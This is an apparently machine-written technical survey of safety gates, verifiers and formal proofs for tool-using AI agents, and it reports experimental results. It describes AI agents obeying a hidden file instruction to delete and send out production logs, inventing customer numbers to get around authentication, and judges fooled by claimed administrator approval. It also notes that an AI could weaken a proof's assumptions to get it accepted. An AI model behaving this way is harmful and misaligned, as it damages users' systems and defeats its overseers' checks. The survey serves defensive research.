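In another experiment, an agent worked through 949 simulated episodes with hidden attacks, first without a gate and then with each of two language-model judges, one with 3 billion parameters and one with 7 billion.

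| Gate | Successful attacks | Calls blocked | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | none | 25.4% |
| 3-billion judge | 4 | 78% | 18.0% |
| 7-billion judge | 30 | 12% | 24.3% |

The smaller judge was safer mainly because it blocked most of what the agent tried to do. In a comparison of 389 matched episodes, a gate using the larger judge prevented 29 attacks, but 22 others succeeded only with the gate in place. After a refusal, the agent tries something else, which can be worse. A designer therefore can't predict a gate's effect from recordings of an agent that had no gate.

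### Turning a written policy into a gate

*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) turns a company's written policy into a gate that ordinary code can run in microseconds. It uses a language model only to draft the rules, not to judge the agent's tool calls. Each rule names some tools and a condition, and blocks those tools either while the condition holds or until it does. The conditions come from a fixed list, and human-written code evaluates each one. Only actual tool results and the user's own messages can change the facts that code checks. The agent's claim that the user has agreed has no effect, and each real agreement covers a single change.

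The language model reads the policy five times and proposes rules, and a program then looks for rules that can't work. For an airline's policy, the program had to repair or reject 37% of the proposals for this reason, and 10 of the 79 proposals remained after duplicates were removed. One instructive mistake came from an online shop's policy, which requires the agent to authenticate the customer at the start of the conversation. The language model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated, including the two lookup tools that perform the authentication, so no conversation could have got past that point. The fix is to exempt any tool that can make the rule's condition true.

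Other rules work mechanically but misstate the policy. A telecom company's policy requires the agent to check that a bill is overdue before it sends a payment request, but the resulting rule forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue. Yu and colleagues found the error by replaying recorded conversations from an agent without a gate. The rule would have refused 47 of the 49 payment requests in successful conversations.

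The gate was tested on τ²-bench, a simulation of customer service in which the tools carry out many forbidden changes instead of rejecting them. Violations were counted with a separate set of hand-written rules, so that the gate was not scored by its own checks.

| | Airline, no gate | Airline, gate | Shop, no gate | Shop, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violations among state-changing calls | 66.3% | 2.6% | 30.8% | 6.9% |
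| State-changing calls carried out | 353 | 116 | 611 | 582 |
| Tasks completed | 39.2% | 47.6% | 52.4% | 50.2% |
| Tasks completed without a violation | 32.4% | 47.6% | 41.0% | 47.8% |

The remaining violations mostly come from parts of the policies that the compiled rules left out or didn't apply to every relevant tool. Some of the improvement depends on a strict reading of the requirement that customers confirm changes. If one "yes" may cover several changes that the agent announced together, the airline's violation rate without the gate is 36.8%, and the shop's gain in safely completed tasks almost disappears.

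In the airline test, the agent completed more tasks with the gate, although it made only a third as many changes. Many of these customers make requests that the agent should refuse. The pattern is clearest for a second model, Llama 3.3, which passed 117 of 250 runs with the gate but made only 28 changes in total, so at least 89 of the successful runs changed nothing. A gate does well on tasks where refusing is correct, and the result may not carry over to work in which most requests are legitimate.

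### Why another study found almost no safe successes

Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, came to a much gloomier conclusion. They used an earlier version of the same simulation and had a verifier check each action before the agent carried it out. The verifier intercepted up to 94% of the unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of their tasks both correctly and without a violation. After a refusal, they went on to complete at most 21% of tasks, and almost none in the harder shop setting. (The 94% is itself uncertain, since the abstract gives it as a share of actions and the introduction as a share of episodes.)

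The set-ups differ in several ways that could explain the contrast.

| | Yu and colleagues | Sah and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What checks a call | Fixed rules and recorded facts | The same language model that acts as the agent |
| After repeated refusals | The call stays blocked | After three attempts, the last proposal goes through |
| What counts as a violation | A state-changing call that breaks one of 16 (airline) or 11 (shop) rules | Any missing authentication, missing consent or invented data in the episode |
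| Language models | Gemma 4 26B, Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-OSS-20B, GLM-4-9B |
| Safely completed tasks | About 47% | Below 5% in most settings |

The second row matters most for a claim of unreachability. Sah and colleagues let the last proposal through so that the conversation could continue, and counted any resulting violations. An agent that persists for three attempts can therefore do what the verifier has just refused, so violations were less likely with the verifier but still reachable.

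The first row probably matters too. Most violations by the more successful agents involved inventing customer numbers to get around authentication. A language model that invents a number may also accept it when acting as the verifier. In NOMOS, an invented number has no effect unless a real lookup confirms it.

The two headline figures also measure different things. The 2.6% is a share of the changes that the agent carried out, while the 5% is a share of all tasks. The 5% is better compared with the 47.6% of airline tasks that the agent in NOMOS completed without a violation. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time, so nobody knows how much each contributes. Dantas and colleagues point out that the pessimistic finding rests on a single study and needs replication.

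Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, also found that fixed rules can help an agent. They wrote four gates by hand for the airline simulation, and the share of tasks that GPT-4o mini completed rose from 29.6% to 42.0%. A repetition with three times as many runs gave almost the same gain. Nearly all of the gain came from one gate, which blocks ineligible cancellations and was right all 161 times it blocked a call. Another gate was right only 5% of the time. In the online shop, where the tools already reject many forbidden changes, the gates added little. If a gate's own code fails, the call goes through. This avoids needless blocking, but for a safety claim the gate should block the call.

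Gates interfere most with legitimate work when it looks like an attack. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, NOMOS reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 46.5% to zero, but the share of ordinary tasks completed also fell, from 79.2% to 70.8%. A user who asks the agent to pay the bill in a certain file wants it to use an account number it finds there, which is also what an attacker wants. On a set of office-chat tasks, tightening one rule to cover all recipients the user hadn't named stopped the 15 out of 105 attacks that had still succeeded, but reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed from 57.1% to 14.3%.

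Some gates have little effect on either unsafe or safe completions. In *OSGuard* (2026), a test of agents that operate a computer, a guardrail reduced unsafe completions from 37.8% to 33.3% and left safe completions at 62.2%. It corrected one unsafe run and stopped another, but it also stopped one run that had been going well.

### Keeping the goal reachable

A gate that refuses everything is perfectly safe, so designers must also require that, from every state the system can reach with the gate in place, some permitted sequence of events leads to a finished task. For the payment agent, a task is finished when the company has either paid the request or properly rejected it. Ramadge and Wonham call a system with this property nonblocking.

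In a finite system, two searches are enough to check whether the agent can finish from every state it can reach. The first searches forward from the start to find every reachable state. The second searches backward from the finished states to find every state from which the agent can still finish. Any state found only by the first search is a trap. Agentproof does this for workflow graphs and found a trap in a brainstorming workflow whose agents took turns forever.

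Checking each rule separately, as NOMOS does, can miss traps. Suppose one rule lets the agent ask a manager for approval only after it has verified the invoice, and another lets it verify an invoice only after a manager has approved the request. Each rule is harmless alone, but together they make the starting state a trap. Yu and colleagues acknowledge this limit and construct a pair of rules that passes their checks but still deadlocks.

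Ramadge and Wonham also showed that if any gate keeps a system both safe and nonblocking, there is a least restrictive one, which permits everything that any other such gate permits. For a finite system, a program can compute it by repeatedly removing states from which an uncontrollable event leads to a violation or to a removed state, and states from which the agent can no longer finish. It stops when no states of either kind remain. In the bank example, suppose that only an approved payment counts as finishing. The program first removes every state with a scheduled payment, then removes the rest because no payment is possible from them. No states remain, so the company learns before deployment that no gate can keep the system both safe and nonblocking, and that it has to change how revocation works.

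Even when the goal is reachable, the agent may not find a way to reach it. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives the agent a verified plan to fall back on. The agent writes a plan with explicit steps and conditions. A verifier then checks that each tool call meets the tool's requirements, that the plan can't get stuck, and that every path obeys the policy. One example plan cancels a flight reservation if the customer booked it less than 24 hours ago. The verifier rejects it because the plan never checks whether the customer has already flown part of the trip.

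During the task, a gate still checks every call, since the agent can depart from its plan. After the gate refuses a call, the agent sees the steps that remain. Across 207 tasks and four language models, SOTERIA's task completion rate was 4.7 to 43.9 percentage points higher than that of the best alternative. It also had no violations, but a violation here means breaking the specifications the gate enforces, so that result mainly confirms that the gate worked.

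MENTOR gives similar help without a complete plan. When it refuses a call, it quotes the relevant part of the policy and suggests a call that would make progress. Anand and colleagues compared MENTOR with AgentSpec, which only blocks calls, and used their own translation procedure to produce AgentSpec's rules. On shop tasks, the model Gemma 4 succeeded in all five attempts at 16% of tasks without a gate, 19% with blocking alone, and 40% when refusals came with advice.

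## Bounding the risk when the transitions are known only from data

When the bank carries out payments some time after they are scheduled, a manager may revoke approval in between, so only a gate that refuses every payment can rule out an unapproved one. If managers rarely revoke approvals, the company may prefer to accept a small risk. It then needs an upper limit on that risk that holds whatever the agent does.

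### From reachability to a probability

The limit has to cover a fixed number of steps, T, because even a small risk per step approaches certainty if the agent continues forever. A controller is whatever chooses the actions, such as a language model. Let Vₖ(s) be the highest probability with which any controller could bring the system from state s into a violation within k steps. In violation states, V is always 1. In all other states, V₀ is 0 and

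Vₖ(s) = max over permitted actions a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · Vₖ₋₁(s′),

where P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′. For each permitted action, the formula averages the risks of the possible next states, weighted by their probabilities, and then it keeps the worst action.

Suppose that in 2% of ordinary transfers and 0.1% of instant ones, the manager revokes the approval before the bank pays, and that the agent makes one payment per step. The worst controller always uses ordinary transfers, so the probability of a violation is V₁ = 0.02 within one step, V₂ = 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.02 = 0.0396 within two, and V₁₀ of about 0.18 within ten. If a gate forbids ordinary transfers, V₁₀ falls to about 0.01.

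A controller that uses the full history or chooses actions at random can't exceed these values. Its risk at each step is an average over the actions it might choose, and an average is never higher than the largest value in it. V is zero exactly when no permitted sequence of at most T steps can end in a violation, so unreachability within T steps is the special case V = 0.

### Four assumptions and a list of outcomes

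In practice, the company doesn't know the 2% and the 0.1%. In *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability*, Baheri and Wei (2026) instead calculate a limit on the risk from an agent's ordinary logs. They reduce the agent's situation to a few yes/no facts, such as whether it may write files, whether it is in a protected directory and whether it has made an irreversible call. The actions are types of tool call, and one of them stops the agent and hands control to a human.

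The method makes four assumptions:

1. The current facts and the chosen action fix the probabilities of the next state, and nothing else in the history matters. Mathematicians call this the Markov property.
2. Harm is permanent, so the system never leaves a violation state. A latch has this effect.
3. The agent can always stop safely, unless a violation has already happened.
4. The tools respond to an action in the same way whoever chose it.

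The engineer must also list every possible outcome of each action in each state. Extra outcomes only loosen the limit, but a missing one can invalidate it, just as a missing operation can invalidate a proof of unreachability.

The fourth assumption lets the company switch to another language model without repeating the calculation. The limit covers every controller, including an attacker who takes over the agent, but it doesn't cover an attacker who changes how the tools respond.

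### How much 10,000 observations leave open

For each pair of a state and an action, the method estimates the probabilities of the outcomes from their frequencies in the logs. It then considers every set of probabilities within a certain distance of the estimate, where the distance is the sum of the absolute differences. The radius is

β = √( (2/n) · ln( (2ᵐ − 2) · R / δ ) ),

where n is the number of observations of the pair, m the number of possible outcomes, R the number of pairs, and δ the permitted chance that the true probabilities of any pair lie outside its radius.

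With two possible outcomes, 100 pairs, 95% confidence (δ = 0.05) and 10,000 observations of each pair, the logarithm is ln(4,000) ≈ 8.29 and the radius is about 0.041. Shifting probability from one outcome to the other changes both probabilities, so the distance is twice the amount shifted. An outcome that never occurred in 10,000 observations may therefore still have a probability of about 2%.

The worst-case recursion assumes that it does, taking the worst permitted action and the worst probabilities within the radius at every step. A program finds these probabilities by moving probability, up to half the radius, from the least dangerous outcomes to the most dangerous. If the logs show 10 revocations in 10,000 instant transfers, the estimate is 0.1% but the worst case is about 2.1%. Over ten payments, the limit is then about 19%, instead of the 1% that the estimate alone would give. With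 a million observations, it would be about 3%.

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) uses Clopper–Pearson intervals, which can give a much tighter limit for rare outcomes because they treat each outcome separately and take account of how rare it was. With the same numbers, they put the probability of an outcome that never occurred below 0.1%. However, the paper uses a simulator to draw a set number of samples for every pair. In ordinary logs, the number of observations can depend on the outcomes, because the agent's earlier results influence which actions it tries next. Baheri and Wei therefore fix a number for each pair before they look at the logs and use only that many observations. If a pair has too few, their method treats it as completely unknown, so any outcome on its list could be certain.

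Neither calculation can prove that an outcome is impossible, however much data there is. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues mention the common workaround of assuming that every possible outcome has at least some minimum probability. If that minimum were 1%, 10,000 observations would almost certainly include any possible outcome. But a company that worries about rare events can seldom justify such a minimum. In Baheri and Wei's method, a transition counts as impossible only if the engineer leaves it off the list, and the reason for leaving it off has to come from the system's design.

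### Choosing which actions to forbid

If the limit exceeds the company's risk budget, the gate has to forbid some actions. Baheri and Wei's program starts by permitting everything, then forbids one action in one state at a time until the limit fits the budget. It ranks the candidates by how much each reduces the risk compared with how often a sensible agent would use it. Simply forbidding as few actions as possible would tend to lock the agent in at the start. The program also keeps the goal reachable where it can. It always finds a gate, because permitting nothing except stopping has zero risk, but it may forbid more than necessary.

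With a risk budget, there may be no single least restrictive gate, unlike in Ramadge and Wonham's theory. Suppose a system moves to one of two states with equal probability, and each state has one safe action and one that always causes a violation. With a budget of 50%, a controller may use the dangerous action in either state but not in both. A gate that permits both dangerous actions is unsafe, while a gate that forbids either interferes with some controller that would have stayed within the budget. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) uses essentially this example to prove that no gate can always be both safe and free of unnecessary interference.

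Hamel-De le Court and colleagues avoid this problem by having the controller specify in advance how it will divide its remaining risk budget among the possible next states. In the example, it could reserve the whole budget for one of the two states. This method allows every safe controller, but a language model would need additional software to track the budget. Baheri and Wei's fixed list of forbidden actions is cruder but requires nothing from the agent.

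### Tests with known probabilities

Baheri and Wei first tested the method on a 7 × 7 grid with a forbidden block of nine cells in the middle. The agent has 16 steps to get from one corner to the opposite one, and its moves go wrong 16% of the time. Without a gate, the worst controller enters the block almost every time.

The program built a gate from 12,000 logged episodes and a budget of 10%, and the gate's certified risk was 0.072. The researchers knew the true probabilities, so they could calculate that the true worst case was 0.009, an eighth of the certified figure. The gate forbids about half of all state-action pairs, but it would forbid only a quarter if the method could use the observations it discards. The certified risk of the same gate falls with more data, from 0.189 with 3,000 episodes to 0.023 with 120,000.

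The 95% confidence refers to the logs, since an unlucky set of logs could produce a limit that is too low. The researchers therefore generated 100 independent sets of 12,000 episodes and built a new gate from each. The true risk was below both the certified risk and the budget in all 100 cases. The same was true in all 100 cases when they used sets of 2,500 episodes.

### Hazards that never appear in the logs

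The second test, which is closer to an agent's real work, uses a simulated file system in which an agent has to get confirmation and then change a production file. The agent causes harm if it gives itself write access to production before confirmation and then writes or deletes something there, or if it deletes something elsewhere and then sends data out. The logs contain 4,000 episodes of a competent agent that never did either. Baheri and Wei built five gates from these logs and let an adversary choose the actions.

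| How the gate decides | Certified risk | Harm by an adversary | Pairs forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats the estimated probabilities as exact | 0 | always | none |
| Considers only the agent that produced the logs | 0, for that agent | always | none |
| Forbids whatever the logs contain fewer than 10 times | not calculated | never | 80.2% |
| Uses Bayesian estimates | 0 | never | 8.3% |
| Uses Baheri and Wei's worst case | 0 | never | 4.2% |

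The gate in the first row certified zero risk because it assigned zero probability to unobserved hazards. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues found the same weakness in three other simulated environments, where gates that treated the estimates as exact often missed the required safety level unless they had a lot of data.

Baheri and Wei's gate blocked the hazards because it treats an untried action as completely unknown, and harm was listed as a possible consequence. Its certified risk of zero probably also comes from these lists of consequences, because with 4,000 observations per pair, a permitted action that could directly cause harm would have added roughly 3% to the risk limit. The gate seems to have made harm unreachable through the actions it still permits, and the observed frequencies hardly mattered.

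The failure in the second row affects any method that learns how one particular agent behaves. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) builds a statistical model of an agent from 30 recorded runs per task and intervenes when the predicted chance of staying safe falls too low. In simulated household tasks, stopping the agent reduced unsafe outcomes from 40.6% to 2.6%, but it also reduced completed tasks from 59.4% to 10.4%. Warning the agent instead reduced unsafe outcomes to 14.1% and completed tasks to 47.7%. The method can be useful, but it doesn't provide a certificate. The researchers calculate that certifying the household models would take between 530 and about 100,000 runs, and a different agent would need new runs.

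### What 1,050 safe episodes establish

Baheri and Wei then put language models behind the gate they had built from the scripted agent's logs. They tested three sizes of Qwen2.5, each at two randomness settings, and the scripted agent. Each of the seven controllers ran 150 episodes. In 39 of the 150, the first file contained a hidden instruction to delete the production logs and email them out.

Without the gate, the share of unsafe episodes ranged from zero to 84.7%, depending on the controller. With the gate, none of the 1,050 episodes was unsafe. The largest model followed the hidden instruction to make a deletion in 31 of its 39 attacked episodes without the gate. The gate blocked every such deletion, and the model completed as many tasks as without it, 55.3% at the less random setting. The middle-sized model's completion rate rose from 3.3% to 38.7%, because after a refusal it went back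 and got the confirmation it had skipped. The smallest model always started with a forbidden call at the less random setting and never completed the task.

If the episodes are independent, the 1,050 safe ones show with 95% confidence that the seven controllers' average rate of unsafe episodes is below 0.29%. The upper limit is 2% for any one controller, with 150 episodes, and about 7% for one controller under attack, with only 39. The scripted agent's episodes are weak evidence for the gate, since that agent was never unsafe without it either. All the attacks used the same instruction and took place in a simulation the researchers designed.

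The test therefore does not bound the risk for an eighth model, a different attack or a real file system. The certificate also covers other models and attacks that act through the agent's choices, but only if its assumptions hold, and they might not hold in a real file system.

### When the recorded facts leave something out

The first assumption is the weakest, because a language model reads the whole history and its output can depend on details that the yes/no facts omit. Suppose the company wants to certify the language model that judges whether somebody approved a payment. People identify 3,000 unapproved requests in the logs and find that the judge caught all of them. The company can then be 95% confident that the judge misses fewer than 0.1% of such requests, and can use this figure as a transition probability.

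But the chance of a miss depends on the text the judge reads, which the agent may have written. Ray's experiment showed that a phrase claiming an administrator's approval can make a judge miss far more violations. If no recorded fact shows whether the text contains such a phrase, neither the 0.1% nor any limit calculated from it holds for an agent that uses one.

Baheri and Wei tested the assumption by checking whether an action's outcomes also depend on the state before the current one. They found no sign of such dependence in the 160 pairs they could test on the grid or the 15 in the file system. When they removed the fact that records confirmation, the test detected dependence in 4 of 7 pairs.

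The test can refute a list of facts but can't confirm it. It covers only pairs that appear often enough in the logs, and it looks back only one state. Looking back further quickly leaves too little data. When Baheri and Wei also took the previous action into account, no pair on the grid had enough observations to test. There is also a theoretical obstacle, according to *Asymptotic nonparametric statistical analysis of stationary time series* (2019). For any chosen number of past states, some test will eventually detect if that number is not enough, but no such test exists for the general claim that some finite number is enough.

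The method can tolerate a limited violation of the assumption. If histories with the same recorded facts lead to probabilities that differ by at most η, in the same measure of distance as before, the engineer adds η to every radius, which raises the certified risk by at most Tη/2. The largest difference Baheri and Wei measured in the file system was 0.08, which could raise the certified risk by as much as 40 percentage points over ten steps. Chance alone could easily produce a measured difference of that size, so it isn't evidence of a missing fact. But the test doesn't rule out a real difference that large, and a certificate that allowed for it would be of little use.

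An engineer who adds a fact after a failed test needs new logs for the certificate, because the old logs influenced the choice of facts.

### Confidence levels for continuous systems

Vehicles and robots have infinitely many states, so a program can't estimate a separate probability for each. The worst-case methods for such systems need a bound on the disturbance. Two methods from 2026 use samples instead, and their confidence levels refer to different things.

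Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, train a neural network to predict how a system moves under one controller. They then use conformal prediction to put a margin of error around each predicted state. They measure the prediction errors on 1,000 other trajectories and choose margins large enough for 90% of them. A new trajectory from the same source should stay within the margins with a probability of about 90%, whatever the distribution of the errors.

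A starting state passes if none of its margins overlaps the failure set. If a share x of N randomly chosen starting states passes, the certified probability of safety is

(x − √( ln(2/δ) / 2N )) · (1 − α) · (1 − δ).

Here α = 0.1 is the chance that the real trajectory leaves the margins, and δ = 0.05 is the chance that the N = 2,000 starting states are misleading. Even if all 2,000 pass, the result is only 0.97 × 0.9 × 0.95 ≈ 0.83, so with these settings the method can't certify a risk below 17%. On a pole-balancing task, it still gave useful guarantees for at least 50 steps, while none of the alternatives did so beyond 20.

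The formula assumes that the 90% applies to every starting state, but ordinary conformal prediction guarantees it only on average, over both starting states and the sets of 1,000 trajectories that the researchers might have collected. *Distribution-Free Probabilistic Environmental Control Barrier Functions with Application to Adaptive Cruise Control* (2026) gives a correction for a single fixed set. To be 95% confident that the margins from 1,000 trajectories cover 90% of new ones, an engineer should choose margins that cover about 94% of the 1,000.

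In *From Global to Local*, Smith, Deglurkar and colleagues (2026) study a drone that has to overtake another one safely. Before the race, they calculate a cautious region of states from which a learned controller should succeed. When the drone is outside this region, a program samples 158 states near the region's edge and simulates the controller from each. If any simulation fails, the program shrinks the sampled area and tries again. If all succeed, the drone relies on the controller within that area.

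| | Baheri and Wei | Ma and colleagues | Smith and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk with a limit | A violation within T steps of a task | A violation within a set number of steps from a random start | For the first region, wrongly counting a random state as safe; for the later areas, failing from a random state |
| What the confidence level refers to | 95%: the logs are not misleading about any transition | 95%: the 2,000 starting states are not misleading | 99.9%: the samples behind one region or area are not misleading |
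| Controllers covered | All controllers behind the gate | One | One |

Smith and colleagues limit both of their risks to 10%. For the first region, the 10% is a share of all sampled states, not of the states that the method counts as safe. If the region contained only a fifth of the sampled states, half of it could be unsafe without exceeding the limit. The 99.9% also applies to each calculation separately, and the drone needed a new local calculation about 670 times in 50 simulated races.

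Smith and colleagues state that their limits hold for randomly sampled states, "not the closed-loop runtime distribution". A racing drone doesn't visit states at random, and its own manoeuvres and its opponent's could keep bringing it into the unsafe 10%. *Chance-Constrained Neural MPC under Uncontrollable Agents via Sequential Convex Programming* (2025) describes a correction for this problem in conformal prediction. If no event's probability differs by more than 5 percentage points between the calibration data and real use, margins that cover 95% of the calibration errors will cover at least 90% of the real ones. The engineer still has to justify the 5-point limit, and can't do so with data collected before deployment alone.

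## Judging whether a proof of unreachability covers the real system

A company that buys payment software may receive a proof that no unapproved payment can take place. The proof is about a formal model, so a reviewer has to judge whether it also covers the real software that sends the money. The reviewer can do this in five checks.

| Check | What failure looks like |
|---|---|
| Ask whether the system can still do its job | The tool can also prove that nobody ever gets paid |
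| Remove one guard and run the tool again | The tool still reports that the violation is unreachable |
| Have a separate program check the certificate | The program rejects the certificate, or there isn't one |
| Compare the code with the formal model | The code can enter a state that the model can't reach |
| Ask which changes call for a new proof | Nobody knows which version of the software the proof is about |

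The example is the repaired version of the model in which the company checks requests in the afternoon and pays them at night. Its three bits record whether an approval is in force (a), whether the request has passed the check (k) and whether an unapproved payment has been made (b). In this version, "revoke" sets both a and k to 0.

### Proofs that are trivially true

Suppose the model has a mistake that makes "check" work only if k is already 1. Since k starts at 0, no request ever passes the check and "pay" never runs. The proof that the violation is unreachable is correct, but only for a model in which the company never pays anybody.

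The reviewer can detect this by asking the tool to prove that "pay" can never run. The tool should fail and return the trace approve, check, pay. If the tool succeeds, the original proof was trivial.

The reviewer should ask the same question about every other operation. If the slip had instead kept "revoke" from ever running, payments would go through and the model would appear to work, but it would leave out the operation that caused the violation in the unrepaired system.

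Assumptions can also make a proof trivial. *AutoSOUP* (2026) describes a test of AI-written proofs about memory errors, in which researchers put known vulnerabilities back into software and counted how many the proofs exposed. Some proofs missed a vulnerability because their assumptions excluded the states in which it appears. In the extreme case, the assumptions contradict each other, so no initial state satisfies them, the reachable set is empty, and the tool can prove any safety constraint.

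### Removing a guard on purpose

The payment model has three guards, and removing any one of them should produce a violation.

| Change to the model | Shortest violation the tool should report |
|---|---|
| "Pay" no longer needs k = 1 | pay |
| "Check" no longer needs a = 1 | check, pay |
| "Revoke" no longer resets k | approve, check, revoke, pay |

If the tool still reports no violation, the guard may be redundant. For example, if "pay" also checked the approval, "revoke" would not need to reset k. The reviewer can test this by removing both guards together. If there is still no violation, either the description of the violation is wrong or the tool isn't working.

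Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues call this negative testing in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017). They applied it to IronFleet, a verified program that lets several servers act as one. IronFleet discards duplicates, so a request that the network delivers twice takes effect only once. The researchers switched this off by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification because its specification didn't mention duplicates. In a payment system, the same omission could let a company pay an invoice twice. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the omission and didn't consider it a bug, but they added a comment to warn other programmers.

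Fonseca and colleagues also found a check that could never fail. Chapar, another verified system, came with an example photo-sharing program. The program was supposed to confirm that anyone who sees the post announcing a photo can also see the photo. Instead, it tested whether the post was there, in code that ran only if it was.

The researchers automated negative testing with a tool that disables random pieces of chosen functions until it finds a change that verification misses. In IronFleet, finding such a change took an average of 18 attempts for one function and about 8,000 for another.

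### Having another program check the certificate

Serious errors have gone undetected despite proofs on paper. *Formal Verification of a Distributed Dynamic Reconfiguration Protocol* (2021) gives the example of EPaxos, a method for several servers to agree on the order of commands. Its designers published it with a formal specification and a manual safety proof, but no one discovered a safety bug until several years later.

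For the payment model, the certificate is the inductive invariant "b = 0, and if k = 1 then a = 1". The checker should read the same model the reviewer approved, since a valid certificate for a slightly different model would not prove the approved model safe.

Requiring a certificate also guards against a tool that reports success by mistake. IronFleet's build program called a verifier and read the result. If the underlying prover crashed, the build program stopped reading before the error message and reported success. A crash would therefore make it accept any program, even one that asserted something false. A reviewer who asked for a certificate would have noticed the fault, because a crashed prover doesn't produce one. Testing the tool on an obviously false claim would also have revealed it.

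### Comparing the code with the formal model

In the model, "revoke" resets a and k in a single step. If the real program writes them to the database one after the other, starting with a, the record is in state 010 between the two writes. If "pay" runs then, the company makes an unapproved payment. Writing k first doesn't solve the problem, because "check" could run between the writes and set k back to 1. The program has to make both changes in one transaction, so that other programs read either both or neither.

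The strongest evidence that code follows a model is a refinement proof, which shows that everything the code can do corresponds to something the model allows. Such proofs have taken a lot of work. *S-Bus* (2026) puts the effort for IronFleet at more than ten person-years, and notes that the makers of the databases CockroachDB, TiDB and etcd publish formal specifications without refinement proofs. The S-Bus system coordinates AI agents that share data. Its developers proved properties of the abstract algorithm and left a full proof about the program code for later.

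A proof about the algorithm is still useful, but a reviewer should report it as a claim about the design. Without a refinement proof, testers can run the code and the model on the same operations and compare their states. This finds mismatches but can't rule them out.

### Where verified systems have gone wrong

Fonseca and colleagues' study is old and examined research prototypes, but it shows where to look for such mismatches. The researchers spent more than eight months reading and testing the code of IronFleet, Chapar and Verdi, three verified systems that keep copies of data on several servers, and found 16 bugs.

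| Where the bugs were | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk | 11 | Verdi cleared its old backup before it had safely written the new one, so a crash in between lost data |
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification didn't mention duplicates |
| Verification tools | 3 | IronFleet's build program reported success after a crash |

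None of the bugs was in the protocols, the rules by which the servers coordinate. The proofs had covered the protocols, and the researchers had looked specifically for bugs in them. In four comparable systems without proofs, users and developers had reported 12 protocol bugs within a year. The researchers warn against comparing the bug totals, because the unverified systems were far larger and had many more users.

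Most of the 11 connection bugs came from false assumptions about the surroundings. Chapar's algorithm needed a network that never loses or repeats a message, but its servers used one that does both. Verdi could crash when a server more than 500,000 requests behind tried to catch up, because a function generated from verified code ran out of memory. The proof did not cover the function's memory use.

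The connecting code and the specifications were typically only a few hundred lines long, so they are a good place for a reviewer with limited time to start. The researchers' test kit, which focuses on these parts, detected 13 of the 16 bugs.

Newer work reports similar results. *Verifying the Rust Standard Library* (2026) describes a campaign to prove that functions in this widely used library are free of certain memory errors. The campaign has found no previously unknown memory vulnerabilities, which suggests that earlier testing was thorough. It did find missing safety annotations, misleading documentation and some arithmetic functions that returned wrong results.

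### What the seL4 proofs assume

seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that keeps other programs apart. Its developers have proved that its C code follows an abstract specification. In a programme run by DARPA, the American military research agency, seL4 and other verified components withstood sustained attacks by professional testers on real systems, including a helicopter with a crew.

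The developers also publish what they have not proved. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists these assumptions:

- About 340 lines of low-level code for ARM processors are correct.
- So are about 1,200 lines that start the system.
- The hardware works as described, and the kernel manages its caches correctly. Caches are small, fast memories that hold recently used data.
- No device that can write directly to memory overwrites the kernel.
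- For the proof that secrets don't leak, the model includes every channel through which information can travel.

The developers say that the last assumption is false. The proof covers information that one program could read from the kernel's stored data, but not information it could infer from timing. Similarly, a status page that shows identical text for every request can still reveal which requests are under investigation if it takes longer to load for them.

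Timing channels are hard to close because programs share the processor's caches. If one program fills a cache, the next one runs more slowly, and the first can use this change in speed to send a secret. In *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification*, Sison (2026) reports that an operating system can prevent this only with hardware support. The operating system has to give each program its own part of a cache, or clear the cache between programs and then wait until a fixed time. The x86 and ARM processors in an earlier study had no instruction for clearing some of these memories, so certain channels were impossible to close.

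An experimental processor based on the open RISC-V design now has the missing instructions. Sison's group is working on a proof that seL4 closes the timing channels on hardware that provides them. The proof would not cover the same software on an ordinary processor.

Sison describes a second gap, between seL4's manual and its abstract specification. Application programmers rely on the manual, but nobody has yet proved that the specification behaves as the manual describes. For example, the operation that waits for a signal returns only after another program has acted, so a proof has to cover everything the kernel might do in the meantime. Sison's group has almost finished such proofs for a few cases.

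### When a claim needs a new proof

A proof applies to one version of the model, the code and the assumptions. The reviewer should ask for a record of all three, and for a build process that blocks the release of software that doesn't match it. The record should also include the configuration, since the properties proved for seL4 differ between platforms and settings.

| What changes | What to repeat |
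|---|---|
| Someone adds an operation, a right or an initial state | The proof and all five checks |
| Someone removes an operation | The check that the system can still do its job, and the comparison with the code |
| Programmers rewrite the code but keep the model | The comparison with the code |
| The company changes the processor, the compiler or the settings | The tests of the assumptions that depend on them |
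| The company changes the rule | The description of the violation, then everything else |
| The company puts a different language model behind the gate | Nothing, if the proof allows the agent to propose any call |
| A test or an incident refutes an assumption | The list of operations, then everything else |

The second row is short because removing operations never makes a new state reachable, although it can make a goal unreachable. The last row would have applied to the test networks from which AI models unexpectedly reached the internet in 2026.

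### Proofs written by AI

Repeating a proof after every change used to take too much work for most software. AI agents could make it routine, and they also make it more necessary because they can write code faster than anyone can review it by hand. In *Safeguarded AI* (2026), Ammann cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 reimplemented a 16,000-line program for biologists, a job that would have taken human engineers an estimated 2 to 17 weeks.

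A sound checker accepts only valid proofs, so no one has to trust the proof's author, and invalid attempts do no harm. For example, if an AI proposes the invariant "b = 0 and k = 0" for the payment model, the checker rejects it because "check" sets k to 1.

The checker can't determine whether the statement it verifies is the one people wanted proved. An AI that can't prove the original claim might get a proof accepted by narrowing the definition of a violation, or by assuming that nobody ever revokes an approval. The reviewer should therefore keep the model, the definition of a violation and the assumptions in files that the AI can't edit.

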